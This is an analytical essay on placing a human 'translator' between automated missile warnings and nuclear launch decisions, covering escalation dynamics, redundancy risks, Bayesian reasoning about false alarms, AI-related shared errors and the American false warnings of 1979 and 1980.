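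A state could reasonably keep some of these reactions fast. Bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, and crews that have started their engines can switch them off again. The state might therefore exempt steps that are reversible and invisible from outside, and require translation for the rest.

**Two states' automated systems reacting to each other.** Suppose a false warning raises one country's alert level. The other country's satellites detect the activity, its software raises its own alert level, and the first country's sensors pick up what looks like confirmation of the original warning. Both systems are now detecting real activity. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, where a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts deliberately without knowing that it has crossed the other side's red line. This sequence can start as accidental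 escalation and continue as inadvertent escalation.

In a simplified model, a translator on one side can be enough to stop an escalation, but only if the other side's response is not too strong. Suppose each side raises its readiness by 1.2 units for every unit it sees from the other. A disturbance of one unit becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing. If a translator halves one side's response to 0.6, each full round multiplies the disturbance by 0.72, and it dies away. If the other side instead responded with two units for every one it saw, each round would multiply the disturbance by 1.2 even with the translator, and the escalation would continue.

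To damp the cycle, the translator would have to notice that the enemy's activity might be a reaction to what the translator's own country was doing. That requires knowing what their own country's bombers and submarines have been doing, which is not normally part of judging incoming missiles. Without that information, a break might slow the escalation without stopping it.

The evidence for this type comes mostly from the Cold War and involves people more than software. According to Bracken, two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American coast in April 1978. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently detected this, and the submarines soon withdrew. After the false warning of June 1980, Pentagon officials told reporters that they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness. Borning reports that they would not rule out a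 chain reaction from another false alert.

Bracken cites the mobilisation of the European armies in 1914 as a precedent for a runaway cycle. People gave every order, but that was not enough to stop the cycle, because the armies were following plans that left little room to halt. Automation could run the same cycle much faster. The Arms Control Association brief adds a newer trigger, in which one country mistakes another's reconnaissance drones for attack drones near its nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation, so the country with the strongest automatic response may be the least willing to put a translator between warning and launch.

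### Accidents a break would not stop

A break does not help detect an attack that the sensors miss. Blair thinks cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection, in which case the first sign of an attack might be a nuclear explosion. A break may also cause more attacks to be missed, because a translator who is good at dismissing false warnings will sometimes dismiss a true one.

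The break can't stop a president from giving a deliberate but mistaken order either. The president might act on bad intelligence about an enemy's plans, with no missile warning for the person in between to judge.

An unauthorised order further down the chain would also bypass the break. Blair reports that a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over the main radio transmitter that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. This added a pause at the receiving end, where crews can catch this kind of accident. The Air Force did not adopt the change for Minuteman missiles in silos, because they might be destroyed during the delay. Torges argues more generally that people who can question an order keep a corrupted one from spreading, and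 that automation removes this check.

Finally, leaders can misjudge a correct warning. Blair, citing a retired general who stood next to President Carter, describes an exercise in which Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed an all-out reply. A perfect translation of the warning would have changed nothing in that exercise, but in a real attack a translator might help by stating clearly that the strike was small.

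### When a safeguard adds risk

Sagan's work also contains an argument against the proposal. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of a book on nuclear accidents, Sagan wrote that each additional precaution "makes a system more complex". Sagan had developed the idea in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a response to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that article, Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this might happen.

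An added safeguard can introduce a fault that defeats the rest of the system, which Sagan calls common-mode error. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A translator's office would bring its own computers, passwords and communications, and an intruder who took them over could send false statements under a trusted officer's name.

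People may also do less because others are keeping watch too, which Sagan calls social shirking. A warning team might pass on a doubtful report because the translator will check it. The translator might then pass it on because the president has advisers, while the advisers assume that two teams have already checked it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards are not like spare parts, because each affects how the others perform. Bunn thinks the problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. A check can also hide the errors it corrects. If translators stop every false alarm from one faulty program, people outside their office may never learn that the program needs replacing.

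The third danger is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. A government might connect less reliable AI to its warning system because a translator is there to catch the mistakes.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas by simulating a simple security system as more guards joined it. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system less secure as it grew, while shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that the mechanisms could work as described but doesn't measure how common they are among real guards or officers.

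Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but think he treated it as the only way to make a system safer. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or decouple its parts. In their view, many of these measures reduce complexity, and redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive options. They cite air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, carefully limits handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

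Whether Sagan's warning applies therefore depends on what a state builds. Replacing the data links between warning and authorisation with one person's statement leaves the system with fewer connections. If the state instead keeps the links and adds an officer to approve what passes through them, the system has the same connections and one more step. The comparison with air traffic control is also limited, because a controller can tell an aircraft to circle but nobody can delay an incoming missile.

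### High-reliability theory and the design of a break

High-reliability theory is the optimistic rival to Perrow's. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they recommend, including leaders who put safety first, independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and learning from near-misses. Here, the theory would favour more than one translator, frequent drills and the freedom to call a warning false.

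Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies were not good counterexamples to Perrow. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, and the researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Staff in these organisations also knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, which can't be true of people waiting for an attack that has never happened. Safety is also rarely an organisation's only goal. A warning centre has to avoid false warnings and report a real attack in time.

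Blair says that in the two false alarms he calls the scariest, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the three the protocol allowed, and their superiors fired them on the spot. If that account is right, other crews learned to be quick. Training alone won't make a translator careful if officers lose their jobs for it.

A design can still draw on both theories, following Perrow's by cutting connections first and using high-reliability theory to support the person who remains. Leveson credits the success of American protection against accidental detonation to three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation keeps stray energy away from the detonators, incompatibility means the weapon accepts only a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate, and inoperability means vital parts stop working if a fire or crash damages the barriers.

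The same principles could guide a break. Isolation would mean having no data link between warning and authorisation. Incompatibility would mean that the authorisation side accepts statements only in a form that warning software can't produce, such as a conversation between officers who know each other. Inoperability would mean that if the translator's post fails, no message passes from warning to authorisation. Software that could imitate an officer's voice would weaken incompatibility, so the officers would need another way to identify each other.

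Each statement needs a time and a number, because Leveson's missile-defence analysis found that an order to stand down could arrive before the order it was meant to cancel. The translator should tell advisers what they checked and what they could not check, so that the advisers don't assume somebody else has checked the rest. Investigators should treat every false warning that a translator stops as seriously as one that got through, and find the fault that caused it.

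A break that blocks warnings when it fails conflicts with the requirement that a president always be able to respond. If an attack destroyed the translator's post, no warning could cross, and the state could retaliate only after the first explosions unless it had a backup translator elsewhere. A Hudson Institute study describes the general trade-off between readiness to use nuclear weapons and the risk of accidents, and suggests that governments concentrate on giving leaders more effective time to decide. Blair proposed a command system that could survive an attack and still send orders afterwards. With such a system, a translator could spend ten minutes on an ambiguous report and the president would still be able to retaliate.

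## What a human check needs in order to work

A translator who receives a warning has to judge how likely it is to be real. The answer depends on how good the detector is, and also on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which is easy to forget in front of a screen full of missile tracks. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

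The left side is the chance that an attack is under way, given an alarm. P(attack), called the prior, is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm. The part in square brackets adds the chance of a true alarm to the chance of a false one.

The real figures are secret or unknown, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false warning on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would give on average about one true warning and 100 false ones. Only about 1 per cent of warnings would therefore be real, even though the detector is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

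The word "confidence" can mislead when officers describe a warning. War on the Rocks describes launch under attack as an option for when sensor data indicates "medium or high confidence" of a threat. If "confidence" means how closely the data match an attack, it could be very high for an alarm that has a 1 per cent chance of being real.

### The same alarm in a crisis

A political crisis changes the prior. The detector in this table is the same in every row.

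| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 91 per cent |

Nobody can know which row of the table applies. An officer who thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, when it is really 1 in 10,000, will be almost certain that an alarm is real when it is probably false. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides are moving forces and watching each other more closely. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 50 per cent in the third row would fall to 9 per cent.

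A second source of evidence can greatly change the odds. Suppose the translator phones a radar station that has the same error rates as the first detector but shares no equipment or software with it. In peacetime, if the radar also shows missiles, the chance of an attack rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Even on the crisis day, when the chance is 50 per cent, a clear radar screen would lower it to 1 per cent. This is why the United States prefers to use two kinds of sensor.

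A clear radar screen is evidence against an attack only if the radar could have detected the missiles by then. A translator who phones the radar station four minutes after a launch in Russia and hears "nothing here" learns nothing about whether missiles are coming, because the radar could not have seen them yet. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a similar risk that officials who use AI to review the safety of nuclear plants will treat the absence of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem.

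### Errors that the software and the translator share

The radar example assumed that the two sources fail independently. A translator is useful on the same condition, and a simple formula shows how much depends on it. Let L be the number of false warnings a year. Let c be the share of them that fool the software and the translator alike, and q the chance that the translator passes any of the others by mistake. The number of false warnings that get through each year is then

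L × (c + (1 − c) × q)

A system that gave ten false warnings a year would be much noisier than the detector above, which would give about one every three years. If the translator wrongly accepts one false warning in a hundred and shares no errors with the software, 0.1 get through each year, or one a decade. If a fifth of the false warnings mislead the translator as well as the software, and one in a hundred of the rest still gets through, the total is 2.08 a year, or about one every six months.

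| Share that fools both (c) | Passed per year, careful translator (q = 0.01) | Passed per year, careless translator (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 2.80 |

In the bottom row, making the translator ten times more careful prevents only about a quarter of the failures. Adding a second translator who looks at the same screens prevents even fewer. If both must agree before a warning is passed on, failures fall from 2.08 to 2.00 a year. The remaining two are warnings that would mislead everyone in that room, however many people were there.

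A translator who can stop false warnings can also stop true ones. If the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and the translator recognises 95 per cent of those, together they catch about 94 per cent. A second translator with the same error rate would lower that to 89 per cent, and would stop only one more false warning every twelve years or so. The money for more translators would therefore be better spent on giving one translator a separate source.

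The formula simplifies by assuming that some false warnings are certain to fool the translator and that all the others are equally likely to, when in reality some are just harder to spot than others. The value of q also varies between officers. The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, points out that another officer might well have trusted the 1983 Soviet warning that Stanislav Petrov rejected.

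### How a translator comes to share the software's errors

An officer who sees thirty red lines on a map, each labelled "ballistic missile", can't tell whether the heat readings behind them were strong or faint, because the software has discarded that information. If the software misclassified sunlight on cloud as thirty missile plumes, the officer would see the same thirty lines as in a real attack.

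Knowing how the software reached its conclusion would help, but with machine learning this is often impossible. As *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains, a learned model is a vast set of numbers that a person generally can't turn into rules that make sense. The article adds that a leader with no other source of information would struggle to judge how reliable the system's recommendation was.

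A 2026 incident shows how an AI error can reach people in a form that hides its origin. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN story, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. Feng (2026), writing in a Chinese state-run newspaper, gives more of CNN's account in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. In that account, an analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write up the findings. The report circulated within the military, and aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake.

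So a human check worked in that case, though late. But the reviewers had far more time than anyone would have in a missile attack, and people can investigate a ship's cargo in several ways.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, has asked how anyone would know that the machine is wrong. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of conference slides, Lin (2025) warned that when AI doesn't work, "you often can't tell that it's not working". Some failures are obvious, such as a missile count that jumps from two to two hundred and back, but the dangerous ones look like correct output.

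Insofar as Lin gives an answer, it is that the evidence has to come from outside, as it does when test data enters a live system. People can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against the facts. This is difficult with missile warning because the final test of whether an attack is real is whether the warheads arrive. Until then, a translator can only compare the warning with other evidence.

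### Epistemic capture

AI may have shaped that other evidence too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, called this danger "epistemic capture" in a speech in Washington on 11 September 2026 (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He considered it more insidious than automation bias, which is undue confidence in a machine's output. His main message was that the gravest AI risks to nuclear operations may come from AI changing what commanders believe to be true, rather than from AI with direct authority over weapons.

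An officer with automation bias has a telephone on the desk and doesn't pick it up. Better training might cure that. Capture can affect even an officer who does everything right and consults the morning intelligence summary, an analyst in another building and a colleague's assessment of the enemy leader's mood. If the same AI model wrote the summary, and the analyst and the colleague both relied on it, the officer has consulted one source three times. In the formula, automation bias raises q, while capture raises c. Shanahan didn't use those terms, but they explain why more diligence would help with automation bias and hardly at all with capture.

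Capture can also develop without anyone intending it. Stein argues that when reviewers routinely see an AI's output before forming their own view, the nature of the review gradually changes in a way the reviewers find hard to notice. Stein was writing about nuclear safety regulators, who have months to think, whereas warning officers have much less time to form their own view.

### A time budget

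How much a translator can check depends on the time available. Bruce Blair estimated that a president facing Russian land-based missiles would have to choose a response by about minute 17 of a 30-minute flight. No public document divides those minutes among the tasks, so the following budget is also an illustration.

Assume the first report reaches the translator two minutes after launch. The translator then spends one minute looking at the tracks before the software has classified them, two phoning a satellite ground station and a radar site, one asking about exercises and space launches, and one writing a statement and reading it out. The president then needs a two-minute briefing. The table gives times in minutes after launch.

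| | Land-based missile, no wait for radar | Land-based missile, radar confirms at minute 12 | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator gets the first report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Translator finishes the statement | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| President has heard the briefing | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Latest moment to choose | 17 | 17 | 2 |
| Time left to choose | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | None |

The last column assumes a 15-minute flight and that the steps after the president's choice still take 13 minutes, so the president would have to choose within two minutes of launch. The briefing alone would take longer than that, even without the translator. With a land-based missile, the translator has time to make some phone calls, but waiting for radar would leave the president only two minutes to choose. This is a serious limitation, because radar is the source that would change the odds most.

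Some of the translator's work can be done while staff set up the call with the president. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, notes that before a president can decide, staff must connect the president to the command system, confirm the president's identity and find advisers, who may be hard to locate. If those steps take five minutes anyway, the translator's five minutes add no delay. The staff could call the president to the phone without saying what the sensors had reported. In practice, a president woken at night would ask why, and the officer would have to refuse to answer or pass on an untranslated warning.

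AI may relieve the time pressure less than its supporters hope. Lin expects AI to bring only nominal or marginal benefits to attack warning, where physics sets most of the limits. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that fast AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, which would cancel the time saved. They also noted that governments can gain decision time without AI and haven't compared the options.

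### If the machine is the better judge

There is a good argument that the person between warning and launch will eventually do more harm than good. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the host, Jordan Schneider, said he would choose a Waymo driverless taxi over an average human driver ten times out of ten. He accepted that AI could not yet match people at judging intentions inside the Kremlin, but expected that within five or ten years it would do much of the work of gathering and analysing intelligence better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". If software becomes better than people at recognising attacks, an officer who overrules it will usually be wrong.

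The earlier numbers give a case where this argument succeeds. With one attack expected every 274 years, a translator who dismisses 5 per cent of real warnings would dismiss one about every 5,500 years. If, as a pure guess, a president who received a false warning would launch once in a thousand times, the detector with a false warning on 1 day in 1,000 would cause an accidental launch about every 2,700 years. A translator who stopped nearly all of the false warnings would therefore prevent nearly two accidental launches for each real attack they dismissed.

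The case for a person who can block the machine weakens as the machine becomes more accurate. If a better detector gave a false warning on only 1 day in 10,000, it would cause an accidental war about every 27,000 years. The translator would then dismiss five real attacks for every accidental launch prevented.

However, these two errors are not equally bad. A country that dismisses a real attack can still retaliate with its submarines if an order can reach them, whereas a launch on a false warning starts a nuclear war. The translator can also make dismissed attacks rarer by passing on doubtful warnings with the doubts stated, instead of stopping them. This leaves the president with more to judge, but a 5 per cent chance of suppressing the warning of a real attack becomes a 5 per cent chance of describing the attack too cautiously.

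The comparison with taxis is also flawed because there have been no nuclear missile attacks on which to test a warning classifier. Driverless cars have made huge numbers of journeys, and the company knows after each one whether the car crashed. A program that always reported "no attack" would have a perfect record so far, so high average accuracy is very weak evidence of how a classifier would perform in a real attack.

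Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for using AI in nuclear decisions. A classifier trained on data from quiet years has few examples of days like those in the lower rows of the table of priors. People have little experience of such days either, and may not handle them well. But a person can notice that a situation is unfamiliar and say so, while a classifier may assign it to the nearest category in its training data. A person is also likely to make different mistakes from the software, which would make their check useful even if they were less accurate.

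A person can also contribute political knowledge. Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, conceded to Schneider that AI agents would probably do much of the intelligence work better, but said that using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision". That is a strong reason to leave the decision to the president. But whether missiles are in the air is a question of fact, and Vaddi's argument doesn't settle whether an officer should be able to overrule software on it.

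The translator makes more modest use of politics. The prior probability of an attack depends partly on whether the two governments were talking an hour ago and whether anyone would start a war with so few missiles, and sensor data contains nothing about either. Software could consider this information if somebody supplied it, but it would then be assessing intentions, which Lin considers riskier for AI than assessing facts because nobody can readily check the result. People misjudge intentions too, and an officer who is sure that the enemy would never attack may dismiss a real attack. A sensible division would let the software identify objects and leave the officer to judge whether they amount to an attack.

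### Raw data, a fallback and drills

The most direct way to stop the translator sharing the software's errors is to show them the data before the software has interpreted it. But satellites produce far too much raw infrared data for anyone to read, so some program has to turn it into a picture. An officer could use an intermediate stage, such as unlabelled plots of the heat readings, and a line to the people who operate the sensor. If Stein is right about reviewers, the translator should also write down a first judgement before seeing the software's conclusion. That would take perhaps a minute of the time budgeted above.

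Lin's checklist of conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear systems includes a fallback, which is a way to keep working with the AI switched off. His provisional assessment of situation monitoring, which includes early warning, is mixed. The stakes are not low, and whether staff could separate the AI from the rest of the system or limit the damage from a failure "depends". Lin does think that people monitoring a situation have adequate time to review the AI's output. That seems right for routine, round-the-clock monitoring, but the time budget suggests that it is wrong for an alarm.

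An older, rule-based program running alongside the new one would give the translator something to compare it with. Both would still use the same satellites, but they would not share training data. Staff would also need to be able to use the fallback. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that staff lose skills as they come to rely on machines, and might panic if the AI failed. A backup procedure probably won't help officers three minutes into an alert if they last practised it two years ago.

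Supervisors can maintain those skills with drills in which they send the translator false warnings without saying so. The drills would also give a weak estimate of q. To be 95 per cent confident that a translator passes on fewer than 1 in 100 false warnings, supervisors would need about 300 drills in a row without a mistake. At one a week, that would take almost six years.

Even then, the drills would cover only the faults their designers had imagined. They can't measure c well, because the warnings that fool everyone will probably also surprise the designers. Frequent drills might also lead officers to assume that every alarm is a test and dismiss a real one. And each drill puts simulated missiles into a warning system, which is a known cause of false warnings. In 2025, Shanahan called exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient" because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear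 command system in a real crisis.

### Decide under attack

All of these remedies have to fit into the same few minutes. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed changing the deadline instead. Having watched many exercises, he thought a president would probably be uncertain in those minutes. The attack may be real or false, and the president may launch or hold back, which gives four outcomes. Holding back when there is no attack results in a close call, and launching in response to a real attack is what the system's designers intended. The two disasters are launching when there is no attack and failing to respond to a real one.

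Winnefeld blamed both disasters partly on the belief that the president must either launch at once or do nothing. The proposed alternative, "decide under attack", would let the president order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers that had taken off at the first warning, and any land-based missiles that survived. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. The president could still launch immediately if certain of the attack.

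Under the proposal, the translator might have an hour to do the job instead of five minutes. The radars would have time to report. If the missiles were due at minute 30 and nothing had exploded by minute 45, the translator would know the warning was false. The proposal does more to make human checking possible than any of the improvements to the translator's desk.

Winnefeld admits that a delayed order still carries one risk. A false warning could lead the president to issue the order, and nobody would cancel it if the command system then failed or the president became incapacitated with no successor available. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable if the events are independent. But the shared-error problem could recur at this later stage, because an intruder able to forge the warning might also be able to block the cancellation.

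The other weakness is that Winnefeld's proposal still lets a president who is certain launch at once, so the delay protects only against warnings that leave room for doubt. Software that reported a false attack with great confidence could push the president to launch immediately. A translator would therefore still be needed, mainly to prevent unjustified certainty. The bombers would also take off before anyone had established whether the attack was real, and the other side might see them.

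### Estimating the risk of the whole chain

Researchers have tried to calculate how often false warnings might lead to war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott published a risk assessment of accidental nuclear war in 1986. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled the risk of the United States or Russia mistaking a false alarm for an attack. Their model uses fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one. It treats false alarms as random events with a certain average rate. Its main inputs are how often the two countries have a crisis, how often false alarms occur, and how likely leaders are to launch in response to one.

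The history of false warnings gives some evidence of how often they occur. The chance that a leader would launch in response to one is much harder to estimate, because no leader has ever done so. Suppose there have been ten serious false warnings and no launches. That record is statistically compatible with a launch chance as high as 26 per cent per warning, and also with a chance of one in a million. Using the first figure in a model gives a result hundreds of thousands of times larger than using the second. Treating false warnings as independent random events is also questionable, because one faulty component can cause several in a week, and a crisis can make both false warnings and launches more likely.

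In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want governments to use such methods anyway. They borrow from the regulation of nuclear power plants, where in 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear weapons, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard. In their example, an AI invents data about a threat. On one branch other systems correct it automatically, on another a human operator compares it with the source data, and on a third both safeguards fail and the false data leads to strike recommendations.

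The translator would be one branch of this tree, so we can calculate what their suggested limit would require. With ten false warnings a year and a translator who shares no errors with the software, 0.1 a year would get through. The chance that a president launches on one of them would have to be below 1 in a million. If a fifth of the warnings fool both the software and the translator, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 20 million. Nobody could show that any president meets either standard.

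Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods have trouble with human and organisational factors, and that countries may find they can't measure the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The method is more useful for comparing designs than for producing a single number. In the example, cutting the shared errors from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would stop about 70 per cent of the false warnings that now get past the translator, and analysts can work this out without knowing how a president would behave.

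## The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The best evidence of how people check a missile warning comes from nine months in 1979 and 1980, when American officers had to judge several false or misread warnings. Declassified memoranda give some of the timings to the second.

Four command posts received missile warnings at the time. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The others were the Pentagon command centre and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators investigating for the Armed Services Committee, explains how the data reached these posts. Satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four. The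 other radars sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, a SAC officer could therefore compare a display of data straight from the sensors with a display of NORAD's results.

Officers discussed suspicious readings in three levels of conference call. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the command posts. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its participants could order early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

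### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The fullest official account is a memorandum to President Carter from Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown explained that a test scenario had entered the live display, and that NORAD's computers had automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

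Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong, because they had direct lines to the sensors. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none of them. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

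NORAD still alerted its interceptors and launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president's emergency airborne command post also took off, without the president or the secretary of defense. The Archive is a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any of them to do so. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and Bracken also thought that missile and submarine bases had automatically raised their alert level. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. This may explain the difference,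 because crews could have received that warning without any order to change their readiness. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and could question the commands involved, which favours his version, although he also had a reason to reassure the president.

### The "wrong tape"

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. Similar versions still circulate. UPI (2019), for example, says NORAD's systems misidentified a missile launch drill as a real attack.

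The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. While developing a new computer system, the 427M, NORAD tested it with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the regular warning display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that a review board had spent four months on the incident and couldn't reproduce the exact failure. He didn't know whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

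Smith is more definite than Hartinger in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from the local Air Force public affairs office. Smith writes that testers ran the simulation on the operational system instead of the offline backup they meant to use. But Smith also writes that command centres notified the president, which the declassified documents contradict, so it is safer to share Hartinger's uncertainty.

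The false warning was possible because NORAD tested new software on the same computers it used to watch for an attack. A more careful operator could have avoided loading the wrong tape but would not have removed that hazard. That December, NORAD officers told Hart they had recognised the problem and recommended a separate test computer, but had not received the money for it.

### Did NORAD endorse the warning?

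A headline published by the National Security Archive gives a more alarming account, in which NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, that an "attack was underway". If that is right, the people whose job was to correct the machines endorsed the error after the Pentagon's conference had already rejected it.

The other evidence is against this. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also mentions eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to assess that *no* strategic attack was under way. NORAD's officers told Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Bruce Blair recalled that warning crews once took eight minutes to cancel an alert, which also fits if he meant this one. Somebody most likely dropped the word "no" when copying or summarising the original sentence.

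In a milder failure, NORAD's staff could not tell for about a minute that the display was false, and they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. The test scenario was realistic enough to fool trained people at first. They rejected it after comparing it with the sensor data, and officers in Nebraska and Washington were able to make the same comparison at least as quickly. None of the documents explains why Brown gave less than six minutes and the Foundation eight, but the conference may have dismissed the warning before NORAD issued its formal assessment.

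### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about that night comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches.

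It is doubtful that this happened on 9 November, or in quite this way. A news story, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), places the alert in the morning and reports that officials did not think it urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders. The National Security Archive accepts Gates's story and suspects that officials hid the call from reporters to avoid frightening the public. But in that case three calls, with time between them for Odom to learn more, would have to fit into the six or eight minutes before officers dismissed the warning.

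Odom had certainly received a frightening call five weeks earlier. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had called him at 4 a.m. on 3 October. A West Coast radar had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and Brown into a call as well, as the rules required, but did not. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) adds that Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom still had no explanation and thought a decaying Soviet space object was becoming a less likely cause. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the warning to a falling rocket body.

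The numbers in Gates's story also resemble those of another night, in June 1980, when a false count jumped from 200 to 2,020. Odom listened to that conference call too and called it "eerie". Brzezinski or Gates may have merged several incidents, but no document settles the question.

If the call did take place on 9 November, it is a good example of a person passing on a warning without interpreting it. Officers at two command posts doubted the warning within a minute, but the White House would have heard a count of missiles and would not have learned of those doubts until the third call.

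The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and sent Carter a complaint on 14 November. He was particularly worried by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had heard about the warning at the time. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, took the complaint more seriously, writing that such false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them was disturbing.

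### March 1980: a real launch, misread

On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time (15 March GMT), the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Hart and Goldwater reported four missiles, all of a type that submarines carry. The warning system estimates a "threat fan" for each missile, the area where it might land, and one of these fans covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

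According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and the emergency airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but that it was prudent to convene it.

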